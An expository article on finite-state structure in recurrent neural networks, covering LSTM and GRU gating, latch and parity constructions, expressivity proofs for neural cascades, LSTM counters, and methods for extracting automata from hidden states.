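# Finite-State Structure and Functional Groups of Units in Recurrent Neural Networks

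## Recurrent networks and finite-state machines

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as text, speech or music, one element at a time. It carries a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, from each time step to the next. Each coordinate of this vector is a unit, which many papers call a neuron or a node. A finite-state machine also processes a sequence one element at a time, but it carries forward only its current state, which is one of a fixed, finite set of states.

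Researchers have long asked whether a trained recurrent network contains a finite-state machine, because an engineer can write out a small one as a table and check every line, which is impossible with several hundred real numbers that change at every step. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count work from 1992 and 1996 on extracting automata from recurrent networks as part of their field's history. Researchers also look for functional groups, which are sets of units that together perform an identifiable part of the task. The evidence for a group is what fails when an experimenter disturbs its units.

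### How the hidden state changes

In a simple recurrent network the new hidden state $h_t$ depends on the current input $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices and $b$ is a vector of offsets. Training sets all three, and they stay the same at every time step. The function tanh squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* that such a unit overwrites its content at each step. An old value therefore survives only if the weights rebuild it every time. Training usually traces an error at the output back through the time steps, and this signal tends to fade, so it is hard to learn that an output depends on a much earlier input.

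Gates help with both problems. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies some other quantity and so lets through all of it, none of it or a part. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, has three gates for each unit and a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, use a compact form. For a single layer, and without the offsets, it is:

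$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1}), \quad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1}), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1})$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1})$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The logistic function σ gives values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays; despite its name, a value of 1 keeps all of it. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ enters the memory. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory enters the hidden state, where the rest of the network can use it.

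The gates take continuous values, although Karpathy and colleagues describe them as binary switches. This matters over many steps, because a forget gate slightly below 1 shrinks the stored value at each step. With the input gate shut, about 82% of the value remains after 20 steps if the forget gate stays at 0.99, but only about 12% remains if it stays at 0.9.

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a simpler design that others soon named the gated recurrent unit (GRU). It has two gates and no separate memory cell. In the notation of Chung and colleagues:

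$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}), \quad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})), \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old hidden state goes into the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$. When it is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current input. The update gate $z_t$ makes each unit's new value a weighted average of its old value and the candidate, so a GRU cannot keep more of the old value without taking in less of the candidate, whereas an LSTM sets the two amounts separately. Here, a $z_t$ near 1 replaces most of the old value. Cho and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which $z_t$ multiplies the old state, so a value near 1 keeps most of it.

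Chung and colleagues compared the three designs at roughly equal numbers of parameters. Both gated networks clearly outperformed the simple one on two sets of raw speech recordings, but all three performed similarly on music data.

### Finite-state machines and parity

A finite-state machine has a finite set of states (one of which is the start state), a set of inputs, a set of outputs, and two rules. The transition rule gives the next state from the current state and input. The output rule gives the output from the current state alone (a Moore machine) or from the current state and input (a Mealy machine). If the only outputs are "accept" and "reject", the machine is an automaton, and the strings it accepts form its language. A regular language is one that some finite automaton accepts.

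Parity is the standard small example. The input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the question at each point is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Two states are enough:

| Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| even (start) | even | odd | accept |
| odd | odd | even | reject |

Given the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine starts in "even", moves to "odd" on the first 1, stays there on the 0, returns to "even" on the next 1 and ends in "odd" on the last 1. The string has three 1s, so the machine rejects it.

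Many different automata accept the same language. An automaton for parity could, for example, count the 1s modulo 4 and accept on counts of 0 and 2. The minimal automaton is the one with the fewest states, and each regular language has only one, apart from the names of its states. Two strings lead to the same state of the minimal automaton exactly when every string appended to both gives two acceptances or two rejections. The empty string and the string "1" differ in their output, so parity needs at least two states, and the table shows that two are enough.

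### Three claims about a network

A recurrent network can do the same job with two units, $u$ and $v$, that use a hard threshold instead of tanh. At each step the network computes the sum $s_t = x_t + u_{t-1} - v_{t-1}$. Unit $u$ is 1 if the sum is at least 1, and unit $v$ is 1 if it is at least 2; each is 0 otherwise. The output is $u - v$, which is 0 for even and 1 for odd.

| Step | Bit read | Sum | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
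|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 (even) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (odd) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (odd) |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 (even) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (odd) |

Calling a recurrent network a "finite-state machine" can mean any of three things. The first is that the network gives the same outputs as the machine for every input string. The second is that the vectors of its whole hidden state fall into a few groups, each representing one of the machine's states, and inputs move the network between groups according to the machine's transition table. The third is that a single unit acts as a finite-state machine, with its value marking the state.

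For the two-unit network, the claims about behaviour and about the whole hidden state are both true. The network visits three hidden vectors, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), but (0,0) and (1,1) both stand for "even". They give the same output and lead to the same successors, so an analyst can merge them and recover the two-state table. The claim about a single unit is false here, because $u$ is 1 in both the "odd" vector (1,0) and the "even" vector (1,1), and $v$ is 0 in both (1,0) and the other "even" vector, (0,0). Whether one unit could hold parity alone depends on the form of its update rule.

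A recurrent network's behaviour is weak evidence about its organisation, as Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) show in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. They fed simple recurrent networks random noise and trained them to produce the same kind of output sequences as several hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a finite number of states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. The networks matched their targets on every statistic measured, including how often each symbol occurs and how often one symbol follows another.

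A fixed point is a hidden state that the update rule maps to itself while the input stays constant, and it is an attractor if nearby states move towards it. With the input held at 0, the parity network has two fixed points, (0,0) and (1,0). Torre and colleagues found a single fixed point, rather than one for each state of the model, and the activity settled there whenever they removed the noise. Under noise, the activity circled along closed orbits, with slow regions that corresponded to different outputs. So there was some discrete structure, but only while noise drove the network, and it did not always correspond one-to-one with the model's states. When the target was a chain of states, lengthening the chain produced no additional slow regions.

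The claim about behaviour is also true in a trivial sense. A computer stores each unit with finitely many digits, so any recurrent network that runs on one has finitely many possible hidden states. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) traces a long-standing conflict in the literature to this fact. Some authors prove that recurrent networks can compute anything a Turing machine can, while others prove that they can only simulate finite automata, and both are right under their own assumptions about arithmetic. But a hundred units of 32 bits each allow up to $2^{3200}$ hidden states, and a table of that size would not explain the network's behaviour, so the claim worth testing is that a small number of states accounts for what the network does.

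Evidence that a single unit tracks a state usually starts from observation. For example, Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, and found individual memory cells that switch on inside quotations. Such a cell follows a two-state machine, with one state for text inside quotations and one for text outside. Observing the cell does not establish that the network's predictions depend on it.

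### Carrying, relaying and computing

A unit can carry, relay or compute a variable. It carries the variable if an observer can read the variable's value from the unit. It relays the variable if information about the variable passes from the input through the unit to the output. It computes the variable if it produces the variable's value from other variables, none of which determines that value alone.

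Suppose a third unit, $w$, copies the bit just read, and so carries that bit. If $w$ has no outgoing connections, it only carries the bit, and removing it would not affect the rest of the network. If the task were to report the latest bit and the only path to the output ran through $w$, then $w$ would relay the bit. The input does not contain the updated parity, so the network has to compute it from the latest bit and the previous parity. A unit that only copied the parity one step later would carry it without having computed it.

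Two quantities from information theory can measure these distinctions. The entropy of a variable, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, is the uncertainty about its value in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The mutual information of two variables, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. If the input bits are fair coin flips, unit $w$ has 1 bit of mutual information with the input bit just read. This would still be 1 bit if the unit always stored the opposite value, but it would be 0 if the unit's value were random and independent of the input.

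When the input bits are again independent and fair, the updated parity shares 0 bits of information with the latest input and 0 bits with the previous parity, but 1 bit with the two together. No unit can therefore get the new parity by passing on just one of them. Relay information is a measure, built from such quantities, of what the input, the output and a chosen set of units have in common. In the two-unit network, $u$ and $v$ each share about 0.31 bits with the parity, and the pair shares the full bit. Ranking the units individually would give both a mediocre score and miss that together they determine the parity exactly.

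Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to read a known variable from the hidden state. A probe on $u$ alone would get the parity right 75% of the time, and a probe on both units would always get it right. But a probe on both units could also recover the latest input bit with 75% accuracy, since (0,0) arises only after a 0 and (1,1) only after a 1. The network never uses that difference, because both vectors give the same output now and after any further inputs. This two-unit example illustrates why Barez and colleagues warn that researchers need to consider carefully what they may conclude from the presence of information in a network.

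A knockout tests whether a network uses particular units. The experimenter disables one or more units, usually by setting them to zero, and observes what the network can no longer do. With $u$ at zero, the parity network outputs "even" for every input. With $v$ at zero, it outputs "odd" from the first 1 onwards, so it still detects that a 1 has occurred but can no longer switch back. Both units are necessary, and the difference between the two failures reveals something about what each unit does.

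### Recurrent networks in current research

Most large language models are transformers, which access earlier text directly instead of compressing it into a hidden state of fixed size. Neuroscientists still use recurrent networks. Torre and colleagues describe how researchers train these networks on a task, then analyze how they work to form hypotheses about computation in the brain.

Recurrent networks have also returned in language modelling, often as linear recurrent networks, in which the new hidden state is a linear function of the old one. Parity has proved a useful test of these designs. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that such networks cannot solve parity at finite precision if their transition matrices have only positive eigenvalues. In a network with one unit, for example, multiplying the state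 by a positive number never flips its sign, but tracking parity through a run of 1s requires a flip at every step. *Yggdrasil* (2026) presents a design that selects one stored transition per layer, which lets it represent every finite automaton.

A network may still fail to learn a solution that it can represent. *M²RNN* (2026) tests models on tracking how three objects change places, a problem with six states. The models were trained on sequences of length 128 and tested on sequences of up to 512. A linear design that can in principle represent the task generalised poorly to the longer sequences, while the GRU and another non-linear network did better.

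## What one unit can compute: proofs and constructions

The smallest machine with a memory is the latch, which engineers also call a flip-flop. It has two states. One input sets it, another resets it, and every other input leaves it as it was. One unit is enough to build a latch:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + 3x_t)$$

While the input $x_t$ is 0, the unit rests wherever $h = \tanh(2h)$. This equation has three solutions: 0 and approximately ±0.96. At 0 the update rule has a slope of 2, so a small deviation doubles at each step and the unit moves away. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so a deviation shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. These two values are attractors, and they serve as the latch's "high" and "low" states. An input of +1 moves the unit from low to high, and an input of −1 moves it back:

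| Step | Input | Value of the unit | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | −0.96 | low |
| 1 | 0 | −0.96 | low |
| 2 | +1 | 0.80 | high |
| 3 | 0 | 0.92 | high |
| 4 | 0 | 0.95 | high |
| 5 | −1 | −0.80 | low |
| 6 | 0 | −0.92 | low |

The recurrent weight $w$, here 2, has to be above 1 for the unit to have more than one resting value. The slope of $\tanh(wh + b)$ is never more than $w$, so if $w$ is 1 or less, the curve never climbs faster than the line $y = h$ and crosses it only once. With a weight of 0.9 and no input, for example, a unit that starts at 0.96 falls to about 0.18 within ten steps. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) prove in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* that a weight above 1 gives three fixed points as long as the offset $b$ lies in a certain range, and that the outer two are attractors. For a weight of 2, this range is about −0.53 to 0.53.

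A practical latch also has to tolerate noise. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2024) gives conditions under which a tanh unit acts as a latch over ranges of inputs and values. For a weight of 2, these conditions allow "high" to mean any value above about 0.71 and "low" any value below −0.71. A total input (here $3x_t$) between −0.53 and 0.53 then preserves the state, one above about 2.9 sets the latch, and one below −2.9 resets it. Between these input ranges, the unit does not behave strictly as a two-state machine. For example, a low unit that receives a total input of 1 once or twice returns to −0.96 afterwards, but three such inputs in a row switch it to high.

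An LSTM unit can store the same bit in its memory cell. Let $s$ and $r$ be separate set and reset inputs, each 0 or 1 and never both 1, and let

$$f = \sigma(10 - 20s - 20r), \quad i = \sigma(-10 + 20s + 20r), \quad g = \tanh(5s - 5r)$$

With no command, the forget gate is 0.99995 and the input gate is 0.00005, so the cell keeps about 96% of its value over 1,000 steps. A command swaps the two gate values, and the cell takes the value of $g$, which is close to +1 for "set" and −1 for "reset". Unlike the tanh latch, this cell does not correct errors. Noise in the stored value persists, and the value slowly decays, unless the recurrent weights feed it back to refresh it.

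### Why one unit cannot compute parity alone

A latch ignores its old state whenever it receives a command. Parity is harder because a 1 has to turn "even" into "odd" and "odd" into "even". Consider a unit of the form

$$h_t = f(wh_{t-1} + vx_t + b)$$

where $f$ is an increasing function such as tanh. Suppose that a cut-off separates the values that stand for "even" from those that stand for "odd". Take one value of each kind, $e$ and $o$, with $e < o$. (If the odd values are the lower ones, swap the names.)

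On input 0 both states must stay the same, so $f(we + b) < f(wo + b)$. Since $f$ is increasing, $we < wo$, so $w$ is positive. On input 1 the states must swap, so $f(we + v + b) > f(wo + v + b)$. This gives $we > wo$, so $w$ is negative. Since $w$ cannot be both positive and negative, the unit cannot compute parity. The input weight $v$ does not help, because it shifts both sums by the same amount. Replacing tanh with a hard threshold does not help either, because the proof only requires that $f$ never decreases.

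The assumption about the cut-off matters because, if $f$ returns its argument unchanged, the unit $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$ counts the 1s, and an output rule that takes the remainder after division by 2 gives the parity. In that design, the difficult step is in the output rule, and the unit's value grows without limit.

The argument also depends on the form of the update rule, and it does not apply to a single GRU unit. Such a unit can have the update gate $z_t = \sigma(40x_t - 20)$, a reset gate held near 1, and the candidate $\tanh(-2h_{t-1})$. When the input is 0, the update gate is almost exactly 0 and the unit keeps its value. When the input is 1, the gate is almost exactly 1 and the candidate replaces the value, turning 0.96 into −0.96 or the reverse. Because the gate multiplies the old state, the unit's recurrent weight is in effect positive when the input is 0 and negative when it is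 1.

### Chains of units

Knorozova and Ronca extend the analysis from one unit to a recurrent neural cascade, a network whose units are arranged in a sequence. Each unit reads the external input, its own previous value and the values of the units before it, but not those after it, so the only loops are from each unit to itself.

Their work rests on Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that a cascade built from only two kinds of simple part can reproduce any finite-state machine. One kind is the latch, and the other is a machine that implements a finite simple group. A group here is a set of reversible operations on the states, and a simple group is one that does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number does not factor into smaller numbers. For parity, the group has two elements, "hold" and "flip", and flipping twice is the same as holding. Setting a latch is not reversible,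 because its old value cannot be recovered from its new one.

The 2022 paper *Automata Cascades* relates machines that need only latches to the star-free languages, which are the languages that a regular expression can describe if it may use complements but not the Kleene star, the operator for "any number of repetitions". For example, the strings with no 1 are the complement of the strings that contain a 1. Even the repetitions of "01" form a star-free language, because apart from the empty string, they are the strings that start with 0, end with 1 and never have the same symbol twice in a row. Parity is not star-free, and neither is the set of strings of even length.

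Knorozova and Ronca prove that cascades of tanh units with positive recurrent weights recognise every star-free language and no other regular language. The same holds for units with a hard threshold.

The first half of the proof constructs a network by splitting the automaton into latches, using Krohn and Rhodes's method, and replacing each latch with a tanh unit. A small feedforward network in front of each unit turns the current symbol and the earlier units' values into "set", "reset" or "hold". Suppose the language is all strings that contain an *a* followed at some point by a *b*. Unit 1 sets on *a*, and unit 2 sets on *b* if unit 1 is already high. On the string *bab*, the first *b* has no effect because unit 1 is low, the *a* sets unit 1, and the last *b* sets unit 2. The feedforward network computes the condition "*b* now and *a* before", and unit 2 stores the fact that the condition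 was once true, so the recurrent unit doesn't do the whole computation even in a network designed by hand.

The second half shows that these cascades cannot go further. If an automaton needs a group, repeating some input symbol can keep it changing state forever. By contrast, under a constant input, the value of a unit with a positive recurrent weight keeps rising if it rises at the first step and keeps falling if it falls. Since tanh is bounded, the value approaches a limit. The extended version of the paper, *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023), proves that the value also converges when the input only approaches a limit. The first unit therefore converges, so the second unit's input converges and the second unit does too, and so on through the cascade. The output would have to keep alternating while the hidden state approaches a single point, which is impossible for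 a continuous output function with clearly separated outputs.

This proof covers only regular languages and leaves open whether such a cascade can recognise any others. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2024) shows that it cannot if the language has an identity symbol, an input that can occur any number of times without affecting the output. It also shows that a three-state machine can then replace each unit. This is about as close as theory comes to the claim that a single unit is a finite-state machine. But the result applies to cascades with positive weights, whereas in an ordinary simple network, LSTM or GRU, every unit can take input from every other.

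Negative recurrent weights extend what a cascade can do. The unit $h_t = \tanh(-2h_{t-1})$ flips between 0.96 and −0.96 at every step whatever the input, so it recognises the strings of even length. It cannot compute the parity of the 1s because it cannot hold its value on a 0. Knorozova and Ronca conjecture that no single ordinary tanh or threshold unit can implement a group. The argument from order above proves this for the two-element group whenever a cut-off separates the two states.

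Multiplication removes the obstacle. In what Knorozova and Ronca call a second-order unit, the input multiplies the old state instead of adding to it:

$$h_t = \tanh(2v_t h_{t-1})$$

If $v_t$ is +1 on a 0 and −1 on a 1, the unit stays at ±0.96 on a 0 and changes sign on a 1, so its sign tracks the parity of the number of 1s. The unit implements the two-element group, which is the smallest finite simple group. Cascades could recognise all regular languages if every finite simple group had a suitable unit, but Knorozova and Ronca construct units only for this one.

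Loops between units are another solution. Latches with unrestricted connections can implement every finite-state machine, and Knorozova and Ronca also prove this for tanh units. The two-unit parity network described earlier has such a loop, because $u$ and $v$ each take the other's previous value as input.

### States spread over many units

A designer can encode a state in a set of units instead of a single one. In one-hot coding, exactly one unit in the set is active at a time, and each unit stands for a different situation. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages, using a network with one unit for each pair of a state and an input symbol. The network's activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its argument if positive and 0 otherwise.

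A network of this size can have one unit for each pair $(q, \sigma)$, which is 1 if the machine was in state $q$ and has just read $\sigma$. The unit adds up the previous values of all units whose transitions lead to $q$, adds 1 if the current symbol is $\sigma$, and subtracts 1. The result is positive only if both conditions are true.

Parity needs four such units. Suppose the network starts with the unit (even, 0) active and reads 1, 0, 1. The active unit is then (even, 1), (odd, 0) and (odd, 1) in turn. The machine is in its "odd" state after both the first and the second symbol, but a different unit is active each time, because each unit detects one transition. Neither unit is active every time the machine is in that state. If an experimenter holds (even, 1) at zero, every unit is inactive from the first 1 onward, because no active unit is left to pass on the state.

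Attractor networks spread each state across many more units. A Hopfield network stores patterns, each of which assigns +1 or −1 to every unit, and its activity settles into the stored pattern most similar to its starting point. Each pattern can represent one state of a machine. Two orthogonal patterns agree in exactly half of the units, so those units cannot be used to tell which of the two is active.

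A classical Hopfield network stays in the pattern it reaches, so it needs an added mechanism for moving between patterns to work as a state machine. In *Memory Flows*, Betteti, Martin and colleagues (2026) add a slow variable that gives each pattern a strength. While one pattern is active, the slow variable strengthens its successor on a prescribed graph and lets the active pattern's strength decline. Once the successor is stronger, the active pattern becomes unstable. The activity then jumps to the successor if the successor's strength is above 1, or collapses to zero if no pattern's strength is. In one simulation, a network with 15 stored patterns cycled through five of them.

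Each pattern in this network has at most one successor, and no input symbol affects the transitions, so the transition table has only one column. A full finite-state machine would need a different transition graph for each symbol, with the input selecting which graph applies. For parity, the graph for 1 would send each of the two patterns to the other, and the graph for 0 would send each pattern to itself.

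### Counting

Unlike a latch, which holds one of two values, an LSTM's memory cell can hold a value with no upper limit. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, show that this lets a single cell act as a counter. With both the forget gate and the input gate at 1, the update is $c_t = c_{t-1} + g_t$, and a candidate $g_t$ of +1 or −1 makes the cell count up or down. The network holds the count by closing the input gate and keeping the forget gate open, and resets it to zero by closing both.

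A counter lets a network recognise non-regular languages such as $a^nb^n$, in which each string is some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. The cell counts up on each *a* and down on each *b*, a few additional states check that no *a* follows a *b*, and the network accepts if the count ends at zero. Two counters are enough for $a^nb^nc^n$. Counters are not enough for palindromes, because a machine with $k$ counters and $|Q|$ states has at most $|Q|(2n+1)^k$ configurations after $n$ symbols. For long strings, this is fewer than the $2^n$ possible first halves the machine would have to distinguish.

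A GRU cannot count this way, because its single update gate cannot keep all of the old value and also add all of the candidate. Its values stay between −1 and 1, like those of a simple tanh unit. Either unit can represent a limited count within that range but, according to Weiss and colleagues, will not generalise well beyond the counts in its training data.

On a real computer, the LSTM's count also has a limit. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a counter that goes up in steps of 1 stops at $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million. To count, the LSTM needs only fully open or fully closed gates, which are easy to maintain, whereas a GRU would have to hold its gates at precise intermediate values.

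Weiss and colleagues then trained networks with ten units. On $a^nb^n$, with $n$ up to 100 in training, the LSTM was correct up to $n = 256$ and used a memory cell as a counter. The GRU accepted strings with one extra *b* for $n$ above 38, well within the training range. On random test strings, the LSTM reached 100% accuracy and the GRU 87%. The LSTM's errors on longer strings came from gates that were not quite fully open. For example, a cell that goes up by 0.99 for each *a* and down by 0.98 for each *b* is off by 1 after 100 of each.

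### Deciding whether a network equals an automaton

One unit could do still more with unlimited precision. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that a single number can hold a stack of symbols, one per digit in base 4. This is how a recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine. Weiss and colleagues point out that with 32-bit arithmetic the number can hold only about 15 symbols.

This power limits what can be verified about a network. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks that assign a weight to every string and calculate with exact fractions. They prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a network assigns the same weights as a given probabilistic automaton. Nor can an algorithm always decide whether the network gives more than a chosen weight to any string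 in a given regular language, as a safety check might require. If the network and automaton are compared only on a finite set of strings, an algorithm can decide whether they match, but it can take exponential time.

If a network assigns probabilities that sum to 1 over all strings, an algorithm can estimate the largest difference between the network and the automaton to any desired accuracy. It can list strings until they account for nearly all of the probability in both models, since the models then can't differ much on any remaining string. But the list may be very long, and the problem is NP-hard even on a finite set of strings, so no one knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that this hardness result extends easily to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision.

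A trained network with finite precision can in principle be compared exactly with an automaton extracted from it. But there are usually far too many hidden states to check, so researchers generally compare the two on sample strings. Even if the two agree on the sample, they may differ on other strings.

### From possible weights to trained weights

An existence proof shows only that some setting of the weights computes a function, and training may produce a different solution or none. Parity has at least four solutions: one GRU unit, two threshold units in a loop, four one-hot units, or two patterns across hundreds of units. A search for a single "parity unit" would succeed only in the first case.

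Dave and colleagues tested how often training produces a counter. They trained LSTMs with six units on $a^nb^nc^n$, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. When the incorrect strings were random, the average accuracy over ten training runs was 99.3%. When the incorrect strings were near misses, such as a string with one *a* too few and one *b* too many, the average was 74.4%, and the results varied widely between runs.

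This looks worse than the 98.6% that Weiss and colleagues' LSTM scored on the same language, with test strings that also included near misses. But their test strings were only about three times as long as those in training, whereas Dave and colleagues went up to twelve times. Dave and colleagues also found that the counters tended to collapse. They trace part of the problem to the hidden state, where the memory cell's value passes through tanh before reaching the output layer. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to 1, so the output layer can distinguish zero from a nonzero count but cannot distinguish large counts from each other.

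For comparison, Dave and colleagues left the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the output layer. These networks averaged 93.1% when the incorrect strings were random and 74.5% when they were near misses. The fully trained LSTMs averaged about the same on near misses, though the best one reached 87.5%.

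## Extracting a finite-state machine from the whole hidden state

Extraction reverses the constructions above, which produce weights from a machine. A researcher records the hidden states that a trained network visits and tries to recover a state table from them. Giles and colleagues extracted automata from small recurrent networks in 1992, and Omlin and Giles developed the method further in 1996. Later researchers have either grouped the hidden vectors, as these earlier studies did, or used the network as an oracle for queries about strings.

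### Grouping the hidden vectors

The grouping method has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on many strings and record the hidden vector after every symbol.
2. Put nearby vectors into the same group. Each group is a candidate state, and the group with the initial vector is the start state.
3. For each group and each input symbol, record which group the next vector falls into.
4. Label each group with the output that the network gives there.
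5. Merge groups that no future input can tell apart.

For the second step, Giles and colleagues divided the range of each unit into equal intervals, so each combination of intervals formed a box in the space of hidden vectors. Omlin and Giles started with few intervals and kept the first automaton that classified the training strings correctly. The number of possible boxes grows exponentially with the number of units. With two intervals per unit, ten units give 1,024 boxes and a hundred units give more than $10^{30}$. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, avoided this growth by using k-means clustering. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these two steps.

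The two-unit parity network from earlier shows the steps at work. A trained network would not have hard thresholds, so let each unit use a steep logistic function instead: $u = \sigma(10(s - 0.5))$ and $v = \sigma(10(s - 1.5))$, where $s$ is again the input plus the old $u$ minus the old $v$. On the string 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 the network produces these vectors:

| Symbol read | $s$ | $u$ | $v$ | Group |
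|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0.000 | 0.000 | A |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | B |
| 1 | 1.987 | 1.000 | 0.992 | C |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.000 | A |
| 1 | 1.007 | 0.994 | 0.007 | B |
| 0 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.006 | B |

No two vectors from different steps are exactly equal, but they lie close to three corners of a square, and any sensible clustering finds three groups. This string leaves two transitions unobserved (A on 0 and C on 1), which other strings supply:

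| Group | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | even |
| B | B | C | odd |
| C | A | B | even |

The last step is minimisation, for which Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, use an algorithm that Hopcroft published in 1971. The algorithm first divides the states by output, here into the blocks {A, C} and {B}. It then splits any block in which the same symbol sends some states to one block and some to another, and continues until no block needs splitting. A and C have the same successors, so their block stays whole and the result is the two-state parity machine.

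### Learning from queries and counterexamples

The other approach starts from the network's answers. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, a second paper from 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav use L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L\* can learn the minimal automaton of any regular language from a teacher. The teacher says whether a given string belongs to the language, and either approves a proposed automaton or gives a string that the automaton misclassifies.

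A network can easily do the first part of the teacher's job. Suppose L\* queries a parity network that accepts strings with an even number of 1s. The network accepts the empty string and "0" but rejects "1", so "1" must lead to a new state. It rejects "10", like "1", and accepts "11", like the empty string. After these five queries, every state has a transition for every symbol, and L\* proposes the two-state machine.

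Approving the proposal is the hard part, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether a network and an automaton are equivalent. Weiss and colleagues approximate the check with a partition of the hidden space, which can start out very coarse. They run strings through the automaton and the partitioned network side by side and look for a conflict, in which two strings reach the same cell of the partition but different states of the automaton. Since the automaton is minimal, some ending must lead to acceptance from one of these states and rejection from the other. The network then reads both strings with this ending attached:

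- If the network's answers match the automaton's, the two hidden vectors do differ in their future behaviour. The cell was too coarse, and the method splits it.
- If an answer does not match, the automaton is wrong. The string is a counterexample, and L\* uses it to build a larger automaton.

If the whole hidden space of the parity network starts as one cell, the empty string and "1" conflict because they share that cell but the network and the automaton both give them different answers. The cell therefore splits. A boundary halfway between (0,0) and (1,0) leaves (1,1) on the same side as (1,0), so "1" and "11" conflict next and cause a second split. Cells split only when there is a conflict, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

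The search for conflicts can also expose errors that a test set misses. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from a network that recognised simple email addresses with perfect accuracy on its test set, and found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

The method needs at least one query for each symbol in each state, so an automaton with 40 states needs at least 80 queries for an alphabet of two symbols and at least 800,000 for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Adriaensen and Maene applied L\* to transformers in 2024, again on formal languages.

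### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that extraction can produce a finite-state machine even where the network has no finite-state structure. A unit with a fading memory illustrates the problem:

$$h_t = \frac{h_{t-1} + x_t}{2}$$

If the inputs are 0s and 1s and $h$ starts at 0, each new input becomes the first digit of $h$ after the binary point and pushes the older digits to the right. After 1, 1, 0, 1, for example, $h$ is 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875. An observer who divides the range into two equal intervals finds a two-state machine that stores the last input. Four intervals give a four-state machine that stores the last two inputs, and eight give an eight-state machine that stores the last three. All of these machines are deterministic and have complete transition tables, so the number of states depends on how many intervals the observer chooses.

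Taking the output into account removes some of this freedom. If the network outputs only whether $h$ is at least 1/2, minimisation reduces every one of these machines to the same two states. If it instead outputs whether $h$ is above $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.707), the binary digits of the cut-off never settle into a repeating pattern, so with unlimited precision no finite automaton gives the same outputs on every string. Finer partitions then keep producing larger machines. Yet with 1,024 intervals, only the interval containing the cut-off can cause errors, so the extracted machine is right on at least 99.9% of long random strings. An extracted machine can therefore score highly on random strings even when no finite machine matches the network exactly.

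Kolen also pointed to sensitivity to initial conditions. The observer may treat two vectors in the same cell as one state because they are so close, but if the network later drives them apart, a single entry in a transition table cannot describe both. In the tanh latch with a recurrent weight of 2, for example, a value of 0.001 ends up near 0.96, while −0.001 ends up near −0.96.

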